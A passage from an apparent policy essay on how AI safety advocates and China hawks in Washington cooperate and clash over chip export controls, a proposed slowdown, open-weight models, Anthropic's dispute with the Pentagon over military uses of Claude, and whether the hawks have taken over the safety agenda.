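| A slowdown | Oppose | Amodei wants agreed limits on the speed of progress | Johnson says China would overtake the United States |
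| A treaty with China | Bargain | Amodei would begin with biological weapons and testing | Bessent is negotiating an incident channel, without limits on development |
| Military use of AI | Oppose | Anthropic refuses two uses of its models | The Defense Department punished it for refusing |
| Open-weight models | Bargain | Anthropic warns of misuse but denies ever seeking a ban | Palantir, a defence contractor, opposes blanket restrictions |
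| Chinese-born researchers | Bargain | Leopold Aschenbrenner wants strict vetting of staff; Anthropic says its quarrel is with the Communist Party | Josh Hawley would make research with any Chinese university a deportable offence |

The two camps have the most to bargain over in domestic safety rules. Senate Republican leader John Thune, who had also predicted new chip limits, was working with Democrats in September on a law to guard against catastrophic risks. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed putting government auditors inside laboratories and giving the federal government the power to shut down AI agents. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked for more in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that independent assessors judged too dangerous.

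*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. In exchange for any federal law, safety advocates would probably have to accept the cancellation of state laws, which the White House wants. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei regards his proposals as a minimum and opposes broad cancellation. Safety advocates therefore have something to trade, but they would be giving up laws they have already won.

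The dispute over open-weight models is narrower than it seems. In July a group of technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, warned Congress against blanket restrictions on them. Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban, though he warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. China hawks have reason to support American open models, which compete with Chinese ones for foreign users, but also to restrict them, because Chinese companies can download them.

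Companies that supported a slowdown didn't necessarily support chip controls. Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's call within hours, but that same month the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. The council argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would do harm. Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's lobbying against the chip bills. Combining chip controls with a slowdown is mainly Anthropic's programme, and it set the company against the White House over the slowdown and against most of its industry over chip controls.

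### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's support for chip controls had already done little to protect it in a dispute with the Pentagon. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That label is normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.

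The two refusals have different reasons. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, which is a safety argument. The objection to surveillance is mainly about civil liberties, since even a perfectly obedient model could carry it out. Pentagon officials replied that they didn't want to use AI in either way, but that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. A hawk can be careful about AI and still take that reply seriously, because a commander would not want to find during a war that a company had disabled a system under its terms of service.

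In his public refusal, Amodei tried to answer the hawks on their own terms by pointing out that Anthropic had argued for chip controls and had given up revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Some hawks in Congress tried to calm the dispute. Senators Roger Wicker and Chris Coons reportedly joined two colleagues in privately urging both sides to settle. Coons is a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, and Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, later agreed to include that bill in the Senate's defence package. Urging a settlement did not amount to supporting Anthropic's limits, however, and the Pentagon still applied the label.

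Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI gave Anthropic clearer support. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their own companies to resist the same pressure. Meanwhile, both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over the work. If another company accepts the terms one laboratory refused, that laboratory's own limits can't keep AI out of autonomous weapons for long, so anyone who wants those limits needs a law or a treaty.

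The administration later reached an understanding with Xi on human involvement in major military operations, which Bessent announced in November. It is similar to Anthropic's condition but looser, because a person could approve an operation in which machines then choose the targets. Still, it suggests that officials objected less to human control than to a company imposing it.

The dispute exposes a difference between safety advocates and hawks that their cooperation on chips can hide. A safety advocate may support both chip controls, which reduce what China's armed forces can do, and limits on military AI, which reduce what America's can do, because unreliable systems are dangerous in anyone's hands. For a hawk, chip controls help the United States in a conflict with China, but limits on military AI may hurt it.

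### Whether the hawks have taken over the agenda

The charge that safety advocates have given up their agenda predates the slowdown debate. The Cairo Review says that after 2021 and 2022, concern about anyone misusing advanced AI became concern about China in particular. On this account, policy came to combine slowing China with helping American companies reach human-level AI first. One way to test the charge is to compare what safety advocates asked for in 2023 with what they had by early December 2026.

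| Request in 2023 | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months in training models stronger than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute's open letter | No government pause, and Trump rejects even a slowdown |
| Licences for advanced AI | Jeff Alstott of RAND | No licensing law |
| Outside testing and audits | The same open letter, and Amodei's Senate testimony | Federal testing exists but is voluntary |
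| Tracking of large amounts of computing power | The same open letter | The Chip Security Act, still pending, would cover exported chips |
| Legal liability for harm caused by AI | The same open letter | Bills in Congress, but no federal law |
| Protection of the chip supply chain and of trained models | Amodei's Senate testimony | Three chip bills in the pending defence bill; mostly voluntary security at laboratories |

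In Congress, the safety advocates' requests that advanced furthest were those the hawks already supported. Requests to bind American AI labs led only to bills and voluntary schemes. The main exceptions came from the states, where legislators such as Scott Wiener passed binding safety laws.

This pattern is better explained by the hawks deciding which of the safety advocates' requests get through Congress than by the hawks changing what the advocates want. Amodei was already asking for protection of the chip supply chain in 2023, and he said in early 2025 that he had long thought America should stay ahead of China. He also did not become less willing to restrain American companies. He wrote in his September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. By 2026 he wanted a slowdown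 and speed limits written into law, which his hawkish allies liked least of all his requests.

The critics have a stronger case when they object to the advocates' arguments. When advocates oppose sales of Nvidia's chips because China must not win, they support a premise that Johnson also uses to reject emergency rules. Amodei still relies on that premise in his November essay, where he calls a pause undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The blogger Zvi makes a related complaint about Anthropic, which hopes to lead the industry so that other companies will copy its safety practices. He thinks that racing to the front also encourages them to race, and that the practices are still "woefully inadequate".

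Safety advocates also found pressure for domestic rules outside their alliance with China hawks. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centres merged with fear of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. Safety advocates had long argued among themselves about whether to work with figures as different as Senator Bernie Sanders and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. By September both men were bringing the advocates' warnings to a large audience. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress on AI. They were worried about what American companies were building, and that concern didn't depend on an argument about China.

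The defence bill could weaken the safety advocates' position in the alliance. If it passes with the three chip measures, the hawks will have most of what they wanted from the partnership and will need less help from groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. Those groups supported the chip bills without getting any promise of votes for compulsory testing in return.
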